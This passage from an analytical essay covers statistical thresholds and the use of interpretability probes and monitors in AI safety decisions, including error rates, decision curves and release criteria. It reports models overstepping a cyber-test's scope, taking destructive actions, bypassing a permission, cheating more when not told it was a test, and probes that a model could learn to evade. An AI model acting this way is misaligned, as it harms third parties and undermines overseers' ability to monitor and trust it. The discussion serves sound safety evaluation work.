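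The bell-curve conversion can also fail badly. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 across single attempts, which corresponds to a d of about 2. Gao set its threshold aiming for false alarms on at most 5 percent of tasks, and the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction.

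Part of the reason is that ten attempts give ten chances for a false alarm. If each has a 5 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Keeping the total at 5 percent requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent per attempt. At that rate, under the bell curves, the probe would be expected to catch about 29 percent of unsafe attempts. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, while an alarm depends only on the highest scores, so the AUC can fall while the alarm improves. In another of Gao's experiments, a new training objective lowered the AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent setting, detection rose from 78 to 81 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent.

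Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set thresholds by weighting the errors. They chose the threshold that minimized

50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary requests + 5 × miss rate on attacks

They gave false alarms the greater weight because attacks are rare. This does not mean they thought a false alarm was worse than a missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

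The same detector can need very different thresholds for different users. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes software that looks for malicious code in Python packages. For the maintainers of PyPI, the main public collection of such packages, the researchers used a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which produced about two false alarms a day. For a company checking 584 packages used in its products, they accepted a rate of 10 percent, which produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. A universal limit of 1 percent would have given the maintainers about ten times as many false alarms, and the company would have given up some detection to save a few minutes a day.

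### Who should choose the threshold?

Researchers who publish a probe's error rates at several thresholds leave the choice to the people who use it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can always do this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
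3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Accepting a hypothesis therefore requires a value judgment.

We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so no single verdict would suit both uses. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each user decide. In interpretability, the claim that a feature detects deception might be probable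 enough for a researcher choosing what to study next, but not for an engineer who would rely on the feature as an alarm.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. I think Jeffrey has the stronger argument, because the vet and the doctor can still act differently on the same reported probability, even if it is uncertain.

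Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), raised a harder problem for Jeffrey. Scientists also risk errors when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, and the people who use their findings never see most of these choices. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, for example, a stricter significance level reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Douglas argued that scientists have to weigh the consequences of such errors themselves because nobody else can.

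Alfano and colleagues made a choice of this kind. They used a language model to label the passages and excluded from the evaluation any passage that its answers didn't clearly identify as harmful or harmless. The published detection rates therefore describe the clearer cases. A user mainly worried about ambiguous requests can't correct for this by choosing a different threshold.

Rudner's argument is still disputed. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in it, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Hicks (2020), in *Comment*, describes a reply that Hicks and two co-authors wrote to Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. For probes, Jeffrey's advice works once the labels are settled, and Douglas's objection is a reason to publish how researchers settled them.

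### Decision curves

Users may disagree about costs, so it helps to show results for a range of them. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in 2006, called *decision-curve analysis*. It calculates the *net benefit* of a test:

net benefit = detection rate × b − false-alarm rate × (1 − b) × w

Here b is the base rate and w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In an example from Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, 10 percent of the men with a suspicious blood result have aggressive prostate cancer. A further test flags 40 percent of these men and 10 percent of the others. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10 percent, which makes a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit is then

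0.40 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.03

The test has the same net benefit as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one has a net benefit of zero. For a doctor with a threshold of 5 percent, though, the test has a net benefit of 0.035, which is less than the 0.053 for doing a biopsy on everyone. The test is the best of the three options only for thresholds between about 7 and 31 percent. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option against the threshold, so doctors can compare the options at their own threshold.

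The same calculation shows when a detector with a given d is worth using. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and one real problem per 10,000 conversations, the detector in the earlier table with a d of 3 beats both ignoring everything and flagging everything if a miss is between 133 and about 40,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For the detector with a d of 0.8, the range is about 1,600 to 11,000, so it is useful to fewer people but still useful to some.

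Net benefit can also reveal miscalibration, which d and AUC don't measure. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. AUC and d would stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk would be told it was 4 percent and might decline a biopsy he needs.

### What a test is worth

Researchers can also use these costs to decide whether to run a test at all. The *value of information* is the amount by which a test lowers the expected loss. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has a hidden trigger, like the sleeper agent described earlier. Delaying a sound model would cost $2 million, and releasing a bad one would cost $20 million. The developer should delay, by the basic rule, if the probability is above 2/22, or 9.1 percent. Without a test, the developer should release the model, for an expected loss of $1 million.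 A perfect test would reduce that loss to zero, so no test can be worth more than $1 million.

An imperfect test is worth less, and its value depends on the threshold:

| d between sound and bad models | Value at a 1% false-alarm rate | Value at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $44,000 | $126,000 (11% false alarms) |
| 3 | $731,000 | $819,000 (4% false alarms) |

Setting the threshold from the costs of error nearly triples the value of the weaker test. If the test costs $50,000 to run, it is worth running at the best threshold but not at the conventional 1 percent.

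A good test can also be useless if its result wouldn't change the decision. If the chance of a hidden trigger were only 0.1 percent, an alarm from the stronger test at the 1 percent setting would raise it to 7 percent. That is still below 9.1 percent, so the developer would release the model whatever the result.

### When costs are unknown or disputed

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the costs of error. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, acknowledges that these costs are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The cost of a missed cyberattack is at least as hard to estimate.

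A fixed cutoff still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but leaves it unstated. For a detector with a d of 3, a score exactly at the 1 percent threshold is about 12 times as common among real problems as among harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real problem, this threshold is best only if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 is, it is best only if a miss is about 8 times as bad. Using 1 percent in both settings therefore treats a miss, relative to a false alarm, as about 100 times as bad in the first setting as in the second. Cohen made his judgment explicit when he recommended 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance criterion, explaining that the combination treats a false positive as about four times as serious as a miss.

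Rough estimates are often enough. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the researcher repeats the calculation with different costs to see whether the decision changes. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold lies

d/2 + ln(k)/d, where k = F(1 − b) / (Mb)

standard deviations above the harmless average. For a detector with a d of 3 and a base rate of one in 10,000, this gives:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best false-alarm rate | Real problems caught |
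|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 93% |

People who disagree about the costs can see here how their disagreement affects the threshold. They may also be able to rule out some rows. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, for example, tested thresholds from 5 to 20 percent because 5 percent is above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation and the researchers thought it would be unreasonable not to act on a risk above 20 percent.

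Kramár and colleagues also published results with missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5. For the type of probe they had selected, misses on short attacks rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent, while false alarms on ordinary requests fell from 0.7 to 0.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they used as a classifier, had the lowest weighted error of any method under the original weights but the eighth lowest under the alternative.

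Another response to uncertainty is to plan for the worst case. The simplest such rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, regardless of the probabilities. Since a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, a monitor that followed this rule would flag every request. Jeffrey objected that worst-case rules treat nature as a malicious opponent, although he allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise.

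The worst case deserves more weight in monitoring for misuse, because attackers, unlike nature, work against the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had recorded against Beam. With the probe at the 5 percent setting, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. A persistent attacker needs only one undetected success, and the attacker in this test had no chance to adapt to the probe.

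### Costs chosen to fit, and tests that don't match deployment

A researcher who sets the costs can pick ones that make a favored method look better. Kramár and colleagues adopted their weight of 5 after seeing that a weight of 1 led to very high miss rates. That was a sensible reason, and they disclosed the change and published both sets of results, so readers can judge how much it mattered. Researchers can also state the costs before they see any test results, or ask the people who would bear the losses to set them.

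Choosing the threshold from the final test results is a similar mistake. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, points out that this fits the decision rule to one benchmark. The study instead used thresholds fixed on other data, and with these its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Even a properly chosen threshold can fail when the monitor is used on different conversations. At the 5 percent setting, the probe tested by Alfano and colleagues flagged 2.5 percent of harmless conversations from their synthetic data, 6.9 percent of those from real deployments, and 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions from a separate collection. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent of tasks, but they gave false alarms on 19 and 20 percent. Miss rates can change even more. In the study by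 Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of attacks placed within very long prompts.

This objection applies at least as strongly to d, which also changes with the choice of texts. Error rates make the failure easy to notice, because a team that expected 5 percent false alarms can count how many it gets.

Counting takes a lot of data when the rate has to be low. Gao gives a formula for the number of independent harmless cases needed before a researcher can be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below a given rate α:

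n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The highest harmless score can serve as the threshold only if the sample of harmless cases is large enough. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent requires at least 59 cases, 1 percent requires 299, and 0.01 percent requires 29,956. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, too few even for a 10 percent limit, so Gao set no threshold for it. Once a model is in use, harmless conversations are plentiful, and a team can keep checking its false-alarm rate against them. The detection rate is much harder to check because real attacks are rare and often go unrecognized.

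## What a safety decision should require of interpretability evidence

AI developers already use evidence from model internals in safety decisions, mainly to monitor deployed models and to assess new ones before release.

### How developers use internal evidence now

OpenAI runs probes on its models' activations as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current internal traffic. In a passage of the GPT-6 Astra system card quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls monitoring an additional layer and says there is no substitute for the model's own alignment.

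Anthropic is similarly cautious. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is also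 cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

System cards also include internal evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. In August, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had exceeded the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In September, Anthropic's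 *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are evidence of models' behavior rather than measurements of their internals.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 contains the nearest thing to a cutoff for internal evidence, a scoring rule quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

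The cutoff of 6 determines which transcripts count, but not how many may count before Anthropic withholds a model. cheema also objects that the card says little about how this awareness changes behavior. Without that information, readers can't tell how much the 43 percent should lower their confidence in the other test results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. One is that the model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior in general and that the company hasn't noticed. None of the eight is worded as a cutoff for an internal measurement.

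### Agents that read activations and agents that read transcripts

If a system card reports what a tool found in a model's activations, someone who had read only the transcript might have reached the same conclusion. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much such tools add. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behavior and looks for its causes by editing prompts:

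1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviors.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each one it edits the prompt, has the target model answer again, and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in code for generating random numbers, and the agent proposed that the parameter names had misled the model. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits and don't treat the written explanations as correct, since a language model wrote them.

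They then gave a second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript, a behavior and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some agents had only this information, while others could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was an SAE, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural language autoencoder. A natural language autoencoder has one part that turns an activation into a text description and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

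None of the tools helped agents predict the results any better than agents that only read the transcript. This was true for two target models and three families of predictor, and neither manual nor automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better changed it.

The agents did use the tools. In the random-number case, the autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating an integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent identify the parameter names as the cause. In other cases, the output missed relevant information or misled the agent. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which the agent could already see in the transcript. They almost never described the causal link between the two, so the agent had to guess it.

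Earlier results were more favorable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with these autoencoders beat baselines at investigating a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped in tests on specially trained models. The two sets of results are compatible because training can give a model a flaw that an ordinary transcript doesn't reveal, whereas most CHIVE behaviors were simple and had causes visible in the prompt.

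With only 30 answers per prompt, the measured change in a behavior can also be off by as much as 25 percentage points. Some labels may therefore be wrong, which would make any advantage from the tools harder to detect. Finding that the tools are no better doesn't establish that they are equally good, which only an equivalence test could show.

Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards usually deal with more sophisticated behavior, and often with what a model believed rather than what caused its action. But many claims about beliefs imply something about causes. For example, Anthropic has written that a model that bypassed a permission viewed doing so as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".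 They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

### Added value and effect size

An effect size describes one source of evidence on its own, but the value of an additional source depends on what evidence the decision-maker already has. The forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* makes the related point that finding something interpretable in a model does not show a safety benefit over simpler methods based on behavior.

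Suppose a transcript reader gives each conversation a suspicion score, and a probe gives it another. The scores separate harmful from harmless conversations by d₁ and d₂, and within each group they correlate at ρ. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the best combination of the two has

d = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose the reader's d₁ is 2. A probe with a d of 1.6, twice Cohen's cutoff for a large effect, adds nothing if its scores correlate with the reader's at 0.8, because the combined d is still exactly 2. A second probe, with a d of only 0.7 and no correlation with the reader, raises the combined d to 2.12, which increases detection from 37 to 42 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Someone who chose between the probes by effect size would pick the first, which doesn't improve detection.

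A tool that adds no accuracy can still be worth having if it is faster or cheaper. OpenAI's probes run on every token the model produces, and having a second language model check each token would cost far more. The CHIVE test compared the quality of predictions, so it doesn't count against using probes this way.

The comparison may also change over time. If models write down less of their reasoning, transcript readers will do worse, and a tool will become more valuable relative to them even if it hasn't improved. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep developing its tools, but it doesn't make today's readouts more reliable. Developers should repeat the comparison for each new model.

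### Three decisions

The same feature or probe can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. The table sets out what a researcher might state for three decisions, with invented thresholds:

| | Choosing which features to study next | Running a monitor | Counting internal evidence toward release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ranking finds useful features more often than chance | The probe catches problems that the transcript reader misses | The model behaves acceptably even when it doesn't think it is in a test |
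| Raw measure | Features out of 20 that survive later experiments | Share of the missed problems that the probe catches | Harmful actions per 1,000 runs with test awareness suppressed |
| Null comparison | 20 features drawn at random | The same money spent on more transcript reading | Steering with an unrelated active feature |
| Threshold | The top 20 | 5 percent | 1 per 1,000 |
| Reason | The team has time to test 20 | Below this, the extra reviews cost more than they save | The case for release assumes no higher rate |
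| Interval | Reported, but it may include zero | Lower end above 5 percent | Upper end below 1 per 1,000 |
| Changed conditions | Reworded prompts | Long prompts, new attacks, harmless security work | Other ways of suppressing awareness, new tasks |

A mistake in choosing which features to study wastes a few days of work. Suppose 6 of the 20 top-ranked features survive later experiments, compared with 2 of 20 drawn at random. The difference is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 44. The team can't be confident that the ranking works, but using it takes no more work than drawing features at random, so the team should use it without waiting for a significant result.

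**Running a monitor.** Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real problem, and a transcript reader catches 60 percent of them. In a million conversations, it misses 40 of the 100 problems. Adding a probe would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, each costing $2 to review. If a missed problem costs $1,000, the probe has to catch at least two of the 40 to pay for itself. Two of 40 is the 5 percent in the table, which follows from the expected-loss rule.

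The company tests the probe on 400 simulated attacks that the transcript reader missed. The probe catches 100 of them, or 25 percent, with an interval of 21 to 29 percent, so it easily passes. Before adopting the probe, the company should find out how many of the 40 missed problems a second transcript reading would catch for the same $2,000. If the second reading would catch 12 and the probe would catch 10, the second reading is the better purchase.

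Simulated attacks matter because recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, though the simulations may not resemble the real problems that everyone missed. The company also has to check whether the probe's label is accurate. A probe for "planning a cyberattack" might pass every test on attacks, and steering with its direction might make the model plan them, yet it could also respond to debugging or defensive security work. The label would then be wrong even though the earlier results were correct, and security engineers would trigger most of the false alarms.

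A probe can also stop working if training teaches the model to avoid setting it off. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of two papers on probes in use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, notes that both systems target misuse by people. Neither addresses this kind of evasion. A good score against human attackers therefore doesn't show that a probe would catch a model that had learned to evade it.

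A developer who counts interpretability evidence toward releasing a model wants to show that the model's good behavior in tests will continue outside them. One way is to suppress its internal representation of being in a test and see whether the model behaves worse. The June system card has a section on such experiments.

To be 95 percent confident that harmful actions occur in fewer than 1 run per 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 independent runs with no harmful actions. If one run contains a harmful action, the developer needs about 4,740 runs in total. Even zero harmful actions could mislead, because steering may have left the model too impaired to do anything harmful. The developer must therefore report how many tasks the steered model still completes, and repeat the runs while steering with an unrelated direction at the same strength. The developer must also show that the steered model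 stopped treating the runs as tests.

Some tests under changed conditions need no access to a model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. By Cohen's measure for proportions, the drop for Fable 5.2 is 0.71, a medium effect, although the model cheated only a fifth as often. The post covers one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results tentative, but it measures the effect of test awareness on behavior, which cheema found missing from the system card. A developer who wants to rely on evidence from a model's internals should show what it adds to a simple test like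 this one.

Developers should also require stronger internal evidence to conclude that a model is safe than to investigate a possible problem. If a readout wrongly suggests that a model is hiding something, the result is only an unnecessary investigation, whereas false reassurance may lead the developer to stop looking. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

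A clean result should be more reassuring when the tool finds known problems more often. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden trigger, and the tool has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the tool finds half of the triggers that researchers plant in test models, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.6 percent. If it finds 95 percent of them, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.3 percent. Both figures assume a real trigger is as easy to find as a planted one.

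### The case for uniform cutoffs

A developer who sets a separate threshold for each decision has many opportunities to be lenient. The company chooses the claim, the measure and the tolerable rate of harm, and it loses money if it delays a release. A uniform cutoff is set before anyone knows which models will fail to meet it. An auditor can quickly check results against it and compare several companies. A manager who wants to release a model that scored 0.75 can't easily argue that a cutoff of 0.8 is too strict this time.

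These advantages matter because outsiders often have little to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect better terms in future. But reviewers with only this much access can't rerun the experiments or rebuild an estimate of expected losses, though they could check whether a reported number exceeds a fixed cutoff.

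Companies also revise their own thresholds. The August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early thresholds may turn out to be badly worded or aimed at the wrong capability. But outsiders have to judge the reasons for each change, which a fixed threshold would avoid.

A fixed cutoff for d doesn't specify how to measure d, which weakens this case. A company could get a larger d by changing the prompts, which raised d from 0.2 to 10 in an earlier example. Two companies that both report a d of 0.8 may have measured different things, so comparing their results would mean little. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify the prompts, the intervention, the output measure and the null comparison. Those are most of the steps in setting a threshold for a particular decision,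 so the regulator could then choose a number that reflects the consequences of that decision.

### Thresholds published in advance

Developers could keep much of the discipline of a uniform rule by publishing each threshold, and the measurement it applies to, before they run the test. This would stop them from trying several measures and reporting only the one that came out well. If a model that should fail has a 5 percent chance of passing on each of five independent measures, it has a 23 percent chance of passing on at least one.

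Anthropic has done something similar for a goal that doesn't involve interpretability. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. It said it would judge this by reporting whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, so anyone can compare it with the announcement. But the company still judged its own success, and "more substantial in aggregate" gave it a lot of discretion. It would have had less discretion if it had promised to find at least as many jailbreaks of a stated severity in a stated period.

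A published plan therefore keeps the advantage of setting the threshold in advance, as long as the developer logs every later change. An auditor can still check the plan if it names the data, the calculation and the threshold, although this takes longer than looking up a uniform cutoff.

The larger loss is in comparability, because two companies may estimate the harm from a missed attack differently and choose different thresholds. They could restore much of it by also reporting error rates at the same few settings on a shared private test set. Readers could then compare the monitors even if one company runs its own at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent.

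Publishing a threshold protects least against commercial pressure, because a company can announce a lenient threshold early and then pass it honestly. Outsiders would see the leniency before the result, when it is easier to object, but publication doesn't give them the power to change it. Many of the people who would be harmed by a mistaken release decision don't work for the company, so someone outside it should approve the estimates of harm behind the threshold. Outside approval matters much less for choosing which features to study, where nearly all the harm from a mistake falls on the researchers.

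### Guidelines and tiers of evidence

Auditors also need to know whether the experiments behind a claim were sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. An engineer who had relied on either of the first two would have had no warning that its explanation was only partly right.

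Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and turn what they learn into guidelines. Early examples of these guidelines include following up a probe with an intervention, running null comparisons, and reporting cases where a method failed. They also want a system that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone later showed that a deception probe detects role-play instead, an auditor could look up every argument for release that relied on the probe.

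Lan and colleagues want their proposed guidelines to set minimal requirements, stay open to revision and leave out arbitrary preferences that lack a strong justification. Cohen's cutoffs would fail that last condition, since he himself called them arbitrary. They draw on MIAME, a standard in biology that lists what researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. MIAME shows that a field can make its results comparable by standardizing reports, without deciding how large an effect must be. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and that nobody should trust an audit system before it has been tested in practice. Their proposal is still mostly a plan, so there is no evidence yet that it would catch mistakes that ordinary peer review misses.

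The Mechanistic Validity website, whose numerical cutoffs had little behind them, offers a more useful scheme on its page *Verdicts*. It grades claims about mechanisms in five tiers, each of which adds requirements to the one before:

| Tier | Main evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the mechanism changes the behavior more than ablating a random set of the same size |
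| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behavior within a stated tolerance, and ablating it affects other behaviors much less |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every component is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true |

The site uses tiers rather than a continuous score because a "validity" of 0.73 would imply precision that the evidence doesn't have. The weakest kind of evidence determines the tier, so an impressive ablation can't compensate for an unreliable measurement. New evidence can move a claim down as well as up. Each verdict must include the strongest and weakest evidence, the scope of the claim and what the next tier would require. An auditor could use this much more easily than a d of 0.8 because it identifies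 the missing experiment.

The tiers rank how well researchers have established a mechanism, not how useful a tool is for making a decision. The sleeper-agent probe described earlier would stay in the lowest tier without an intervention, but it could still be an excellent alarm if its error rates stayed low on new conversations. The site's examples of validated claims come from toy models, such as a small network trained on one kind of arithmetic. A regulator who accepted only validated mechanisms would therefore exclude nearly everything researchers know about the models that companies release.

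A developer could instead publish the lowest acceptable tier for each kind of claim and the threshold in raw units. The "proposed" tier is enough for a feature on a list of leads, and for a probe that raises an alarm if its error rates are good enough. If the case for release depends on a claim that suppressing one representation makes a model stop treating its situation as a test, the claim should be at least "mechanistically supported". The developer would then have to show that the intervention does what the argument assumes and little else.
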